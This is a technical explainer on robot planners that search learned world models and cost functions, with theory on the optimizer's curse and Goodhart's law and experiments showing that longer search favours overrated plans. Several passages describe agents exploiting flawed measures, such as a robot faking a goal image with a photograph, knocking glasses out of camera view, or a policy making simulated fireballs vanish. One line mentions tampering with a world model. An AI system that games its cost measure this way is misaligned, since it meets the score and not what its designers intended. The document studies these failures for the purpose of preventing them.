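# Planning at run time against learned world models and cost functions: how search exploits their errors

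## How a system plans with a learned model and a learned cost

A robot or other agent that plans with a learned world model tries out actions in a simulation, then carries out the ones that came out best. The simulation is the *world model*, a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. A *cost function* assigns a number to a state or a plan, and lower is better. Each time the agent has to act, a search procedure called the *planner* looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.

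Control engineers have used predictive models in this way since the 1950s, as LeCun recounts in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), but they traditionally derived the models from known physics. Newer systems learn the model from data, often from camera images, and some also learn part of the cost. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *DINO-WM* that an agent without a planner must already have a solution to every task when its training ends, whereas a planner can take on a goal set afterwards. But a planner ranks plans only by their ratings, so a plan that the model or cost function wrongly favours rises in the ranking just as a good one would.

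### The planning objective

An encoder network turns the camera image $o_1$ into a *latent state* $\hat z_1$, an internal vector that stands for the situation in place of the pixels. The world model $f$ takes over from there:

$$\hat z_1 = \mathrm{enc}(o_1), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(\hat z_t, a_t).$$

Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so the model runs $H$ steps ahead without another look at the world, and small early errors can grow. Given a cost function $C$, the planner looks for the actions $a_1$ to $a_H$ that minimize the cost of the states the model predicts:

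$$(a_1^*, \dots, a_H^*) = \arg\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H} \; \sum_{t=1}^{H} C(\hat z_{t+1}).$$

Often the task is to make the world look like a goal image $o_g$. The simplest version of the cost then keeps only the last term, the squared distance between the final predicted state and the encoded goal, $\|\hat z_{H+1} - \mathrm{enc}(o_g)\|^2$.

The network $f$ learns to predict the next state along recorded trajectories, and a planner performs this minimization only after training. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) treats this mismatch between training and use as the root of many planning failures. The planner can propose action sequences unlike anything in the recordings. Even this simple distance-to-goal cost is partly learned, because the encoder, itself a trained network, determines which situations count as close together.

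### One planning cycle

Zhou and colleagues use a small navigation task called Wall, in which a wall with one door divides two rooms. The agent starts in one room, and its goal is given as a picture of itself at a spot in the other. Its world model was trained on 1,920 recordings of random movement, each 50 steps long. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) later ran the same model with each model step covering a block of five moves and each plan spanning five blocks, or 25 moves. A move in the plane takes two numbers, so a plan is a list of 50 numbers.

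One cycle of *model predictive control* (MPC) then goes like this:

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into latent states.
2. The planner draws 300 plans at random. For each one the world model predicts five latent states in a row, and the cost function measures how far the last of them lies from the goal. Most of these plans lead nowhere useful, but a few happen to drift towards the door.
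3. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest plans, draws 300 new ones that resemble them, and goes on in this way for 30 rounds. By the end it has scored 9,000 plans and called on the world model 45,000 times, and the agent has not yet moved.
4. The agent carries out the opening moves of the plan that results.
5. The camera supplies a new image, and the cycle starts again from where the agent really is, which may not be where the model predicted.

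Designers choose how much of a plan a system carries out before it replans. The robot-arm planner in Meta's *V-JEPA 2* paper (2025) executes one action before replanning. The planner in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) executes all 25 moves first.

The length of the horizon matters too. If the plan covers only a few moves, the lowest-cost option may well be to press up against the near side of the wall, which is close to the goal in a straight line. Only a plan long enough to go round through the door can beat that. Designers can lengthen the horizon, but then more prediction error accumulates. Alternatively, they can add a *critic*, a learned function that predicts the cost still to come after a given state. A good critic would predict a high future cost for the spot by the wall because it is a dead end.

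### How the planner searches

The sampling in steps 2 and 3 is the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). It keeps a bell curve over plans, with a mean and a spread for each action. Each round, it samples plans from the curve, scores them, and refits the curve to the few with the lowest cost (the "elites"). The curve narrows, and CEM returns the final mean, which may be a plan it never scored. If the wall has two doors, the average of a plan through the left door and a plan through the right one would hit the wall between them, although in practice the curve tends to settle on one side. Maes and colleagues note that CEM isn't guaranteed to find the best plan and works poorly when there are many actions to choose.

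*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) also samples variations on a current plan and scores them with the world model. It has no cut-off between elites and the rest. The new plan is a weighted average of all the samples, where sample $i$ with predicted cost $J_i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-J_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-J_j/\lambda}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ controls how strongly the average favors low-cost samples. A small value gives nearly all the weight to the lowest-cost sample, while a large one weights all samples almost equally.

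*Gradient-based planning* does without the crowd of samples. It starts from one plan, runs it through the world model, and computes how the predicted cost would change if each action changed slightly. This is possible because the model is a differentiable network, so the derivative passes back through the whole chain of predictions to the actions. Each action then moves a little way downhill:

$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta \, \frac{\partial C}{\partial a_t},$$

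with $\eta$ as the step size. One rollout per round replaces 300, which is a large saving when plans are long or a robot has many joints. The slope it follows, however, is the slope of the model, and a network that predicts well on its training data can still have misleading slopes. Zhou and colleagues tried both methods and got better results from CEM.

Planning by sampling can be slow. In one measurement, a cross-entropy method (CEM) search with ten rounds of 100 samples took 53 seconds on one graphics card. LeWorldModel encodes an image with about 200 times fewer tokens, the units its predictor processes, and completes a plan in under a second, which leaves time for larger searches.

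### Policies, which act without searching

Many robots and game-playing agents don't use a planner. They use a *policy* instead, a network that takes in the current state and outputs an action in one pass, without comparing alternatives. Developers train it beforehand, either to imitate recorded behaviour or with reinforcement learning.

LeCun's paper includes both a reactive policy, "Mode-1", and planning with the world model and the cost, "Mode-2". LeCun likens the pair to the fast and slow thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described. Because Mode-2 is laborious, a policy network is trained to reproduce the actions the planner chose, so that the agent can learn to act without planning each time. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) combines a policy with planning differently. It trains one network that can act directly as a policy or propose several actions for its own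 world model to rank.

A planner runs a new optimization against the world model at every cycle, possibly for a new goal, and each one is another chance to find an error in the model. A policy also makes mistakes, and it may have learned some of them if it was trained against a faulty world model, but its optimization is finished by the time it acts.

### Energy and inference by minimization

LeCun and collaborators often write "energy" where control engineers write "cost". The word comes from energy-based models, which Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, explain in general terms. Such a model has a function $F(x, y)$ that gives a low number when $y$ goes well with $x$ and a higher one when it does not. If $x$ is a snowy road and $y$ a driving speed, slow driving gets low energy. An ordinary network would compute a speed from the road in one pass.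 An energy-based model finds its answer by minimization,

$$\check y = \arg\min_y F(x, y),$$

and so can represent a situation with several acceptable answers. The energies are in arbitrary units and need not add up to a probability distribution, since only their order matters to the choice.

Planning has this form. The known part $x$ is the current image together with the goal, the unknown part $y$ is the action sequence, and $F$ is the predicted cost. The objective in *V-JEPA 2* is a "goal-conditioned energy function". It sums the absolute differences between the features the model predicts and the features of the goal image, and the planner minimizes it with CEM.

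Dawid and LeCun caution that the training data do not determine a single energy function. Training lowers the energy of combinations that occur in the data and must keep it higher elsewhere, but many functions agree on the observed points and differ between and beyond them. A planner evaluates the function at whatever points the search reaches, including points where the energy depends more on the architecture and training method than on any observation.

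### LeCun's design, module by module

In the 2022 paper, LeCun combines these parts into a proposed autonomous agent. All of the agent's modules are differentiable, so the actor can use gradients to improve a plan, though LeCun allows for other kinds of search where the cost changes abruptly.

The perception module estimates the current state of the world from the sensors. The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the results of a proposed sequence of actions. Since the world is only partly predictable, LeCun wants the model to represent several possible futures, with an extra input variable that selects among them. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

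The cost module is where the designers' wishes enter. It adds an intrinsic cost (IC) to a trainable critic (TC), and each of those is itself a weighted sum of terms:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i \, \mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j \, \mathrm{TC}_j(s).$$

The intrinsic terms are hard-wired, and training may not alter them, because LeCun wants to rule out a drift towards bad behaviour. For a robot, they might register excessive force, heat or a low battery. LeCun also imagines terms for curiosity and for finding human pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) mentions breaches of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" as another source of intrinsic cost. The terms' weights and inputs can still change, because the configurator sets the weights $u_i$, and the state $s$ that each term receives comes from perception or the world model, both of which are trained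 networks.

The critic learns to forecast the intrinsic cost. It retrieves from memory a past state $s_\tau$ and the intrinsic cost a while later, and adjusts itself to shrink the error

$$\|\mathrm{IC}(s_{\tau+\delta}) - \mathrm{TC}(s_\tau)\|^2.$$

The stored states may be ones the agent perceived or ones the world model predicted during planning. If the world model predicted them, its mistakes can carry over to the critic.

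The actor proposes action sequences, receives an estimated cost for each, and searches for the sequence with the lowest one. It sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors, and the process repeats.

Guardrails became explicit in a later lecture. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, separates a task cost, which measures the distance to the goal, from guardrail costs, which are immutable terms meant to ensure safety. The task cost applies to the end of the plan. The guardrail costs apply to every state along the way, so the actor minimizes

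$$C_{\text{task}}(\hat s_{H+1}) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_k G_k(\hat s_{t+1}),$$

where each $G_k$ is one guardrail. A robot that reaches the goal by way of a collision would therefore pay for the collision. LeCun calls the scheme identical to MPC, and rests on it the claim that such systems are controllable and safe by design. As the formula shows, the guardrails apply to predicted states. A collision that the world model fails to foresee adds nothing to the cost of the plan that causes it.

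Much of this was a sketch in 2022. In Meta AI's account of the proposal, the open problems included exactly how to train the critic and how to build the configurator.

### Systems that plan this way

Several working systems implement the core of the scheme. Most use a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), LeCun's name for a network that predicts the encoded form of what comes next rather than its pixels.

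- DINO-WM, by Zhou and colleagues, takes a ready-made image encoder called DINOv2, leaves it unchanged, and trains only the predictor.
- LeWorldModel, or LeWM, by Maes and colleagues, trains its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels, with 15 million parameters and a few hours on one graphics card.
- JEPA-WM, by Basile Terver, LeCun and others, joins pretrained visual encoders to predictors that take actions as input, as *VJEPA* (2026) summarizes it.
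- V-JEPA 2-AC, from Meta, adds an action-conditioned predictor to a frozen video encoder, learns from about 62 hours of robot video, and controls real arms in two laboratories absent from that video.

Tian and colleagues group all four as planners of the same type. Each has an encoder, a world model, a measure of distance to a goal image and a search procedure. They lack the hard-wired drives, trained critic and guardrails that LeCun proposes, so their successes and failures are evidence about errors in world models and only indirectly about the rest of his proposal.

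### Two gaps

Three things are easy to confuse when evaluating a plan. The *predicted cost* is what the cost function gives when applied to the model's forecast. The *realized cost* is what the same function gives when applied to what actually happened after the agent carried out the plan. The *intended outcome* is what the designers wanted, and there may be no formula for it.

Predicted and realized cost differ when the world model is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues measure the difference in a simulator by executing the plan, encoding the final image, computing its distance to the goal, and subtracting the distance the model predicted. In the Wall task, a plan may score well because the model predicts that the agent will pass through the door when it actually gets stuck. Tian and colleagues show a DINO-WM plan that ends on the wrong side of the wall.

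When the cost function is wrong, a plan can have a low realized cost without producing the intended outcome. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and the cost compares only the final image with the goal image. The robot drags the cup across a row of glasses, which fall behind the counter and out of the camera's view. The model may have predicted every detail correctly, and the realized cost is low, but the designers did not want the glasses knocked off. Guardrail terms can narrow this gap, but they cover only the harms for which somebody wrote a term.

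A critic can contribute to the gap between predicted and realized cost or to the gap between realized cost and intended outcome. If it forecasts a fixed cost, as LeCun's critic forecasts the intrinsic cost, its errors fall in the first gap, along with those of the world model, and can be found by comparing the forecast with the cost that later accrues. LeCun also allows for cost terms that an agent infers from watching expert teachers. Such a term doesn't forecast a fixed cost, so later events can't show that it is wrong in the same way. If the agent misreads what the teachers were trying to achieve, the error falls in the second gap.

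The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. More data and better predictions shrink the gap between predicted and realized cost, but they do not fix a badly chosen cost function. They could even make its consequences worse, since the agent becomes better at achieving what the function rewards.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure that tracked a goal stops tracking it once people optimize the measure hard. A planner optimizes hard, and it ranks plans without regard to why they score well. Tian and colleagues distinguish two ways a plan can earn a good rating: it leads to the goal, or the model has rated it too favourably. The winner among 9,000 candidates will tend to be both fairly good and overrated, and a longer search has more chances to find a larger error. The cost function can also be exploited, because a plan can achieve a truly low cost either as the designers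 hoped or through a loophole. A search that drives the cost below anything ordinary behaviour would reach has more opportunity to find the loopholes. But when the errors are small compared with the real differences between plans, more search finds better plans.

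## Why searching harder selects errors: the theory

Take $N$ plans. Each has a true value $V$ and a score $S$ that misses it by some error $E$:

$$S = V + E.$$

For a planner, the score is the negative of the predicted cost and the true value $V$ is the negative of the realized cost, so higher is better for both. (If the concern is a badly chosen cost function, $V$ instead measures how well the plan achieves the intended outcome.) The planner picks the plan with the highest score. Best-of-n, which draws several answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score, has the same structure.

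### The optimizer's curse

Even if the errors average out to zero over all plans, they don't for the top-ranked plan, because a plan is more likely to rank first if its error makes it look better than it is. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Their example has three options, all worth zero, and unbiased estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is, on average, 0.85 too high.

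The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a mistake in their simulation and raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart. At three standard deviations, it falls to 0.07.

With many candidates, it helps to assume that $V$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and that $E$ is independent of it and normal with variance $s^2$. The scores then have variance $1+s^2$. Write $m_N$ for the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's expected score is

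$$\sqrt{1+s^2}\; m_N.$$

Of any given score, a fraction $1/(1+s^2)$ is real on average, since that is the share of the variance that comes from $V$. The winner's expected true value is therefore

$$\frac{m_N}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

A good approximation for $m_N$ is $(0.2069 \ln \ln N + 0.942)^4$, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. If the errors vary as much as the true values ($s = 1$), the results are:

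| Plans scored, $N$ | $m_N$ | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 300 | 2.88 | 4.07 | 2.03 |
| 9,000 | 3.83 | 5.42 | 2.71 |

In this model, half of the winning score is error on average, and the overestimate grows from 1.09 to 2.71 as the search widens. The winner's true value grows too, so a longer search does no harm on average, but the real gain is only half the increase in score.

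The standard Bayesian correction multiplies each score by $1/(1+s^2)$. This removes the disappointment, but if $s$ is the same for every plan, all scores shrink by the same factor and the same plan wins. The correction changes the choice only when some plans are more uncertain than others, so their scores shrink more.

A cross-entropy (CEM) search departs from this model in two ways. First, its plans are not drawn independently, so once an overrated plan is among the elites, many of the next round's samples are likely to share its error. Second, $s$ can change from round to round. Tian and colleagues carried out 50 candidates from single rounds of a search on the Wall task and compared predicted with true costs. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real at round 10, but only 44% at round 20, which means $s$ rose from about 0.4 to about 1.1. This is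 probably because the plans surviving by round 20 differed little in true cost, so errors accounted for more of the differences in predicted cost.

### When more search makes the result worse

For the true value of the chosen plan to fall, there must be misjudged plans that a short search rarely finds and that outscore all others when a longer search finds them. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a true value of −3, lower than all but about one in 740 ordinary plans, but the model scores it above every ordinary plan. The ordinary plans behave as before, with $s = 1$. A search that draws any misjudged plan will choose one, and the chance of drawing at least one is $1 - 0.999^N$.

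| Plans scored, $N$ | Chance of at least one misjudged plan | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.05 |
| 300 | 26% | 0.73 |
| 9,000 | over 99.9% | −3.00 |

The expected result improves up to about 60 plans, where it reaches 1.37, and then gets worse. A designer who tested the planner with 10 samples would almost always see sensible behaviour. The winning score does not show this decline, because it keeps rising as more plans are searched.

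The same thing can happen without a separate class of misjudged plans if the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Suppose an error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. Errors above 7 are only 37% rarer than errors above 6, whereas for a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, values above 7 are about 770 times rarer than values above 6. So if true values are normal and errors have this heavy tail, an extremely high score is almost certainly due to one very large error.

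Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for a search that accepts only options scoring above a threshold and keeps raising that threshold. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the accepted options returns to the average of all options. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error tail is instead lighter than any exponential, as with normal errors, and the true values have no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

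El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed cases where the true value lies between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the result improves and then levels off as selection gets stricter. With power-law errors, it improves and then falls sharply to where it would have been with no selection, even in an example where the errors' standard deviation was 1/256 that of the true values. Their rough rule for power-law errors is that when score and true value have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995. On the Wall task, CEM keeps the top 10% in every round, but the rule applies only if its errors follow a power law.

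Errors that are independent of a plan's true cost can, at worst, make the chosen plan no better than average. For a search to do worse than average, as in the table, the errors must favour bad plans. Using distance to a goal as the cost creates some of this bias. Distance can't be negative, so the model can underestimate a plan's cost by at most the plan's true distance from the goal. That limit is zero for a plan that reaches the goal and ten for one that ends ten units away, so the largest underestimates are possible only for the worst plans.

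Dependence of this kind can do damage even when the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which mediocre options get noisy scores and all others get exact ones. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the noisy mediocre options, so the winner stays mediocre however hard the search. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the case where value and error are both normal and have covariance $c$. Far out in the tail, each extra unit of score brings

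$$\frac{1+c}{1+s^2+2c}$$

units of true value. They show that this stays positive as long as the errors vary less than the true values. When the errors vary more, it can turn negative: with $s = 2$ and $c = -1.5$, each extra unit of score costs a quarter of a unit of true value. In their second example the largest errors go to the worst options and have a heavy tail. The true value there falls all the way to its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is *lighter*. How heavy the tail is therefore doesn't settle the matter by itself.

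### Why gradients find errors faster than sampling

Sampling comes across an error by luck, whereas a gradient points towards it. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the predicted cost with respect to the $i$-th number in the plan, and allow each number to change by at most $\varepsilon$. For small changes, the largest possible reduction in predicted cost is

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |g_i| = \varepsilon \, \|g\|_1,$$

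and the planner gets it by moving every number by $\varepsilon$ in its own downhill direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this step as a way to fool image classifiers.

A plan for the Wall task has 50 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by $\varepsilon$ changes the predicted cost by one unit. If each number moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel, and the predicted cost typically changes by about 7 units, rising half the time. The best of 300 random changes would lower it by about 20 units, and the best of 9,000 by about 26. One gradient step lowers it by 50, because it moves every number in the direction that reduces the predicted cost. To match that, random sampling would have to hit the one right combination of signs out of $2^{50}$, about a million billion.

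This advantage is only in lowering the predicted cost, though some of the reduction may be real. When an agent crosses an open room, its final position depends only on the sum of its sideways moves and the sum of its forward moves. That leaves 48 independent ways to change the plan without changing where the agent ends up. With a perfect model, the predicted cost would have no slope along any of them. If a learned model produces slopes there, they are pure error, and a gradient planner follows them as readily as real ones.

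It is less clear how fast the problem grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the gain to grow in proportion to that number. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that the typical weights in a layer shrink as its number of inputs grows. It proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the gain grows with the square root of the number of inputs. In its experiments, the dependence persisted after training and faded only under strong regularization, which keeps the slopes small. If the square-root rule carried over from image classifiers to world models, going from 50 action numbers to 200 would double the gain from one gradient step.

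The formula holds only for small changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that image networks bend more along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones, so the slope at one point poorly predicts the effect of a large step. A gradient-based planner partly avoids this problem by taking many small steps and recomputing the slope each time.

### How errors build up over the horizon

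A simple bound shows how fast prediction errors can grow. Let $\delta$ be the most that a single prediction can miss by, and let $L$ be the factor by which the model magnifies a small difference in its input state from one step to the next. The accumulated error $e_t$ then obeys

$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_H \le \delta\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $H\delta$ when $L = 1$. Take $\delta = 1$ mm and 25 steps. If differences shrink, as when a ball settles into a bowl, $L$ might be 0.8, and the error stays below 5 mm. With $L = 1$ the limit is 25 mm. With $L = 1.2$, as when a ball rolls off a ridge, it is 472 mm.

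Over five steps, the error can reach only 7.4 mm even with $L = 1.2$. This is one reason to have each prediction cover several moves, as the Wall model does when it covers 25 moves in five predictions. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because predicting further ahead is usually harder, which makes $\delta$ larger.

These figures are upper bounds. With $L = 1$ and step errors in random directions, 25 errors of 1 mm would typically put the forecast off by about 5 mm. The forecast would be off by 25 mm only if all the errors pointed the same way. Search tends to favour such plans, because a plan whose errors all move the predicted state closer to the goal gets a lower predicted cost than an otherwise similar plan whose errors cancel.

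The value of $\delta$ also isn't fixed. After a few steps, the model is predicting from its own slightly wrong states, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Its errors there may be larger than any test on recorded data would suggest.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a world model by its validation loss, the average error of its predictions on recordings held back from training. A planner can do badly even with a model whose validation loss is low. If the model overrates one plan in 1,000 by 10 units and the recordings sample plans evenly, those errors add only 0.01 to the average. Regions missing from the recordings add nothing, however wrong the model is there.

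In general, a low average error puts no limit on *regret*, the amount by which the chosen plan falls short of the best one available. The average can stay low despite an error of any size, provided the error is confined to a rare enough region. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more surprising case, in which the errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of true value. The tail of overestimates is slightly heavier for worse options, which is enough to make the expected true value of the selected option fall without limit as selection gets stricter.

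A bound on the *largest* error does limit regret. Suppose no plan's score is off by more than $\eta$. The chosen plan scores at least as high as the truly best plan, its score overstates its value by at most $\eta$, and the best plan's score understates its value by at most $\eta$, so the regret is at most $2\eta$. But developers seldom know the largest error over all possible plans. A compromise is to keep the planner close to recorded behaviour, where the average error is informative. *Quantilizers* do this by choosing at random among the top-rated share of ordinary plans.

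Image classifiers can do well on average and very badly in the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. After one gradient-sign step on each image, it got 99% wrong. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved that, for a synthetic dataset in many dimensions, any model's error rate limits how far inputs can be, on average, from the nearest mistake. Even a very low error rate leaves mistakes close to typical inputs. They don't claim to have proved this for real images.

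A lower validation loss did not make the search more reliable when Tian and colleagues recalibrated the LeWorldModel network for TwoRoom, another task of moving from one room to the next. The loss fell from 0.066 to 0.012, yet the share of problems that CEM solved at some point in its search but no longer solved at the end rose from 7% to 10%. The rise is modest and comes from one task.

### The four kinds of Goodhart failure

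*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal under optimization. All four have counterparts in planning.

*Regressional* failure is the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems facing agents that are part of their environment, calls it the easiest kind to overcome and suggests Bayesian inference as the remedy.

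*Extremal* failure happens when optimization pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the learned relationship was only a local approximation. A model trained on gentle pushes may treat the distance an object slides as proportional to the force, which works until a plan includes a hard shove. In other cases the world behaves differently past some point, as when the object tips over. The gradient and compounding errors both help move a planner into such regions. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change can be abrupt.

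In *causal* failure, the agent's own action breaks the link between measure and goal. In a robot's recordings, the camera shows a cup on the shelf because one is there. A robot can get the same image without moving the cup by holding a photograph of a cup on the shelf in front of the lens. The world model may predict this correctly, so the failure lies in the gap between realized cost and intended outcome.

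*Adversarial* failure requires a second agent with goals of its own. The planner finds what Tian and colleagues call an "adversarial plan" without any such agent, usually through an extremal or regressional failure. *When the World Lies* (2026) describes a true adversarial case, in which an attacker tampers with a world model so that it gives misleading costs where a CEM planner will sample.

### What has to be measured

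The results of these calculations depend on how a given model's errors are distributed, which is an empirical question. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. That suggests the errors are light-tailed too but doesn't establish it, and Kwa and colleagues thought the errors were probably not independent of true quality.

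Testers can measure a world model's errors directly in a simulator, but ruling out rare errors takes many trials. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in 1,000 is badly misjudged, a tester would have to carry out about 3,000 random plans without finding one that is. Even then, the result would apply only to random plans, and a planner stops sampling at random after its first round.

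## Experiments on planners that search through a learned world model

To test whether a planner has overrated a plan, experimenters save the exact state of a simulator, run the planner, execute the plan it returns, and compare the actual cost with the predicted cost. They then restore the saved state and test another plan, perhaps one from an earlier round of the same search. This would be nearly impossible on a physical robot, because nobody can put every object back exactly where it was.

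The evidence therefore comes from simulators, and mostly from small tasks, such as a dot crossing a room or an arm moving one object. It provides exact counts for those tasks but doesn't show how often a robot in a real kitchen would run into the same errors. Comparing predicted and realized costs also doesn't reveal faults in the encoder. If the encoder gives almost the same latent state to a cup on the shelf and a cup behind it, both costs will be low even if the cup ends up in the wrong place. Most of the studies therefore also count successes, using positions read directly from the simulator.

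### Early observations, 2017 to 2021

In *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions*, Henaff, Whitney and LeCun (2017) tested a planner on mazes in an 8-by-8 grid, where the agent moved north, south, east or west. To follow gradients, the planner treated each move as a blend, such as 60% north and 40% east, and rounded it to a pure move at the end. It solved 25.6% of the mazes with a world model trained only on pure moves, and 94.0% with one trained on moves blurred by random noise. The plans it found with the first model consisted of blends unlike any training input, and the model predicted far too much reward for them. Henaff and colleagues compared this to the way adversarial images fool a classifier. Rounding may also explain some of the difference in success rates, because it can turn a blended plan into quite a different one.

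Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned imitation of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived. The agent was a small policy network, so it found errors to exploit during training, not at run time. It learned to move in ways that kept the imitation monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. A setting called temperature controlled how random the imitation game was. At the lowest temperature, the agent survived 2,086 steps in the imitation but 193 in the real game, where random play survived 210. The agent's exploits explain only part of that gap, because at this temperature the imitation monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did. At a higher temperature, the imitation was harder than the real game, and the agent scored 918 in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game.

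*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) is the closest forerunner of the recent experiments. It plots predicted and true reward side by side as the planner works. The two stayed close when the task was to balance a pole on a cart using one motor. On a simulated two-legged runner with six motors, gradient-based planning kept the predicted reward high while the true reward fell. The effect was weaker with the cross-entropy method (CEM).

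Boney and colleagues also planned the operation of a simulated chemical reactor, using a model trained on about half a million steps of data. After 10,000 gradient steps, the plan moved the valves abruptly, the plant's actual behavior diverged from the forecast, and the pressure exceeded its limit. The reactor has only three valves, but a 300-step plan contains 900 numbers, so a gradient planner has 900 directions in which to find errors in the model.

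*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) checked whether the planner, rather than the learned model, was at fault by running planners with the true simulator as their model. The learned model frequently overestimated the reward, while the simulator did not. The overestimates were worst in tasks where two moving bodies touch, such as catching a ball in a cup, and the paper attributes them to the abrupt changes in motion around the contact.

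### Success after each round of the search

These early papers showed that the effect exists, mostly through individual plots. Tian and colleagues set out to count how often it occurs. They used the released DINO-WM model for the Wall task and the released LeWorldModel networks for TwoRoom and Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. They ran the standard 30-round CEM search and, after every round, executed the current plan from the original starting state.

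On Wall, the share of 148 problems solved rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The median predicted cost fell throughout, but the median realized cost began to rise after round 11.

The decline was much smaller on the other two tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, or eight and six problems out of 200. Each peak is the best of 30 rounds, chosen afterwards, so luck inflates it slightly, an instance of the optimizer's curse. On Wall the drop is about 25 problems, too many for this effect to explain. Even on Cube and TwoRoom, the later rounds did not improve results in the simulator. Over the whole search, the predicted cost fell by a factor of between 30 and 200 on all three tasks.

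Searching 900 plans per round instead of 300 did not significantly improve success either. With 900 plans, success after 30 rounds was 0.45 on Wall, 0.59 on Cube and 0.76 on TwoRoom.

### How often a search abandons a plan that worked

Tian and colleagues summarize a planner's behaviour in one number. They take all the problems that the planner's current plan solved after at least one round, and ask what share of them the final plan fails:

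$$\text{adversarial rate} = \frac{\text{problems solved after some round but failed by the final plan}}{\text{problems solved after some round}}.$$

On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some point but had lost 64 of them (52%) by round 30. The test was repeated on thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. The additional tasks are PushT, in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position, PointMaze, in which a ball rolls through a maze, and Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target.

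| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved after some round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWorldModel | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWorldModel | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWorldModel | 16% | 25 of 152 |
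| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| PushT | CEM with LeWorldModel | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWorldModel | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWorldModel | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

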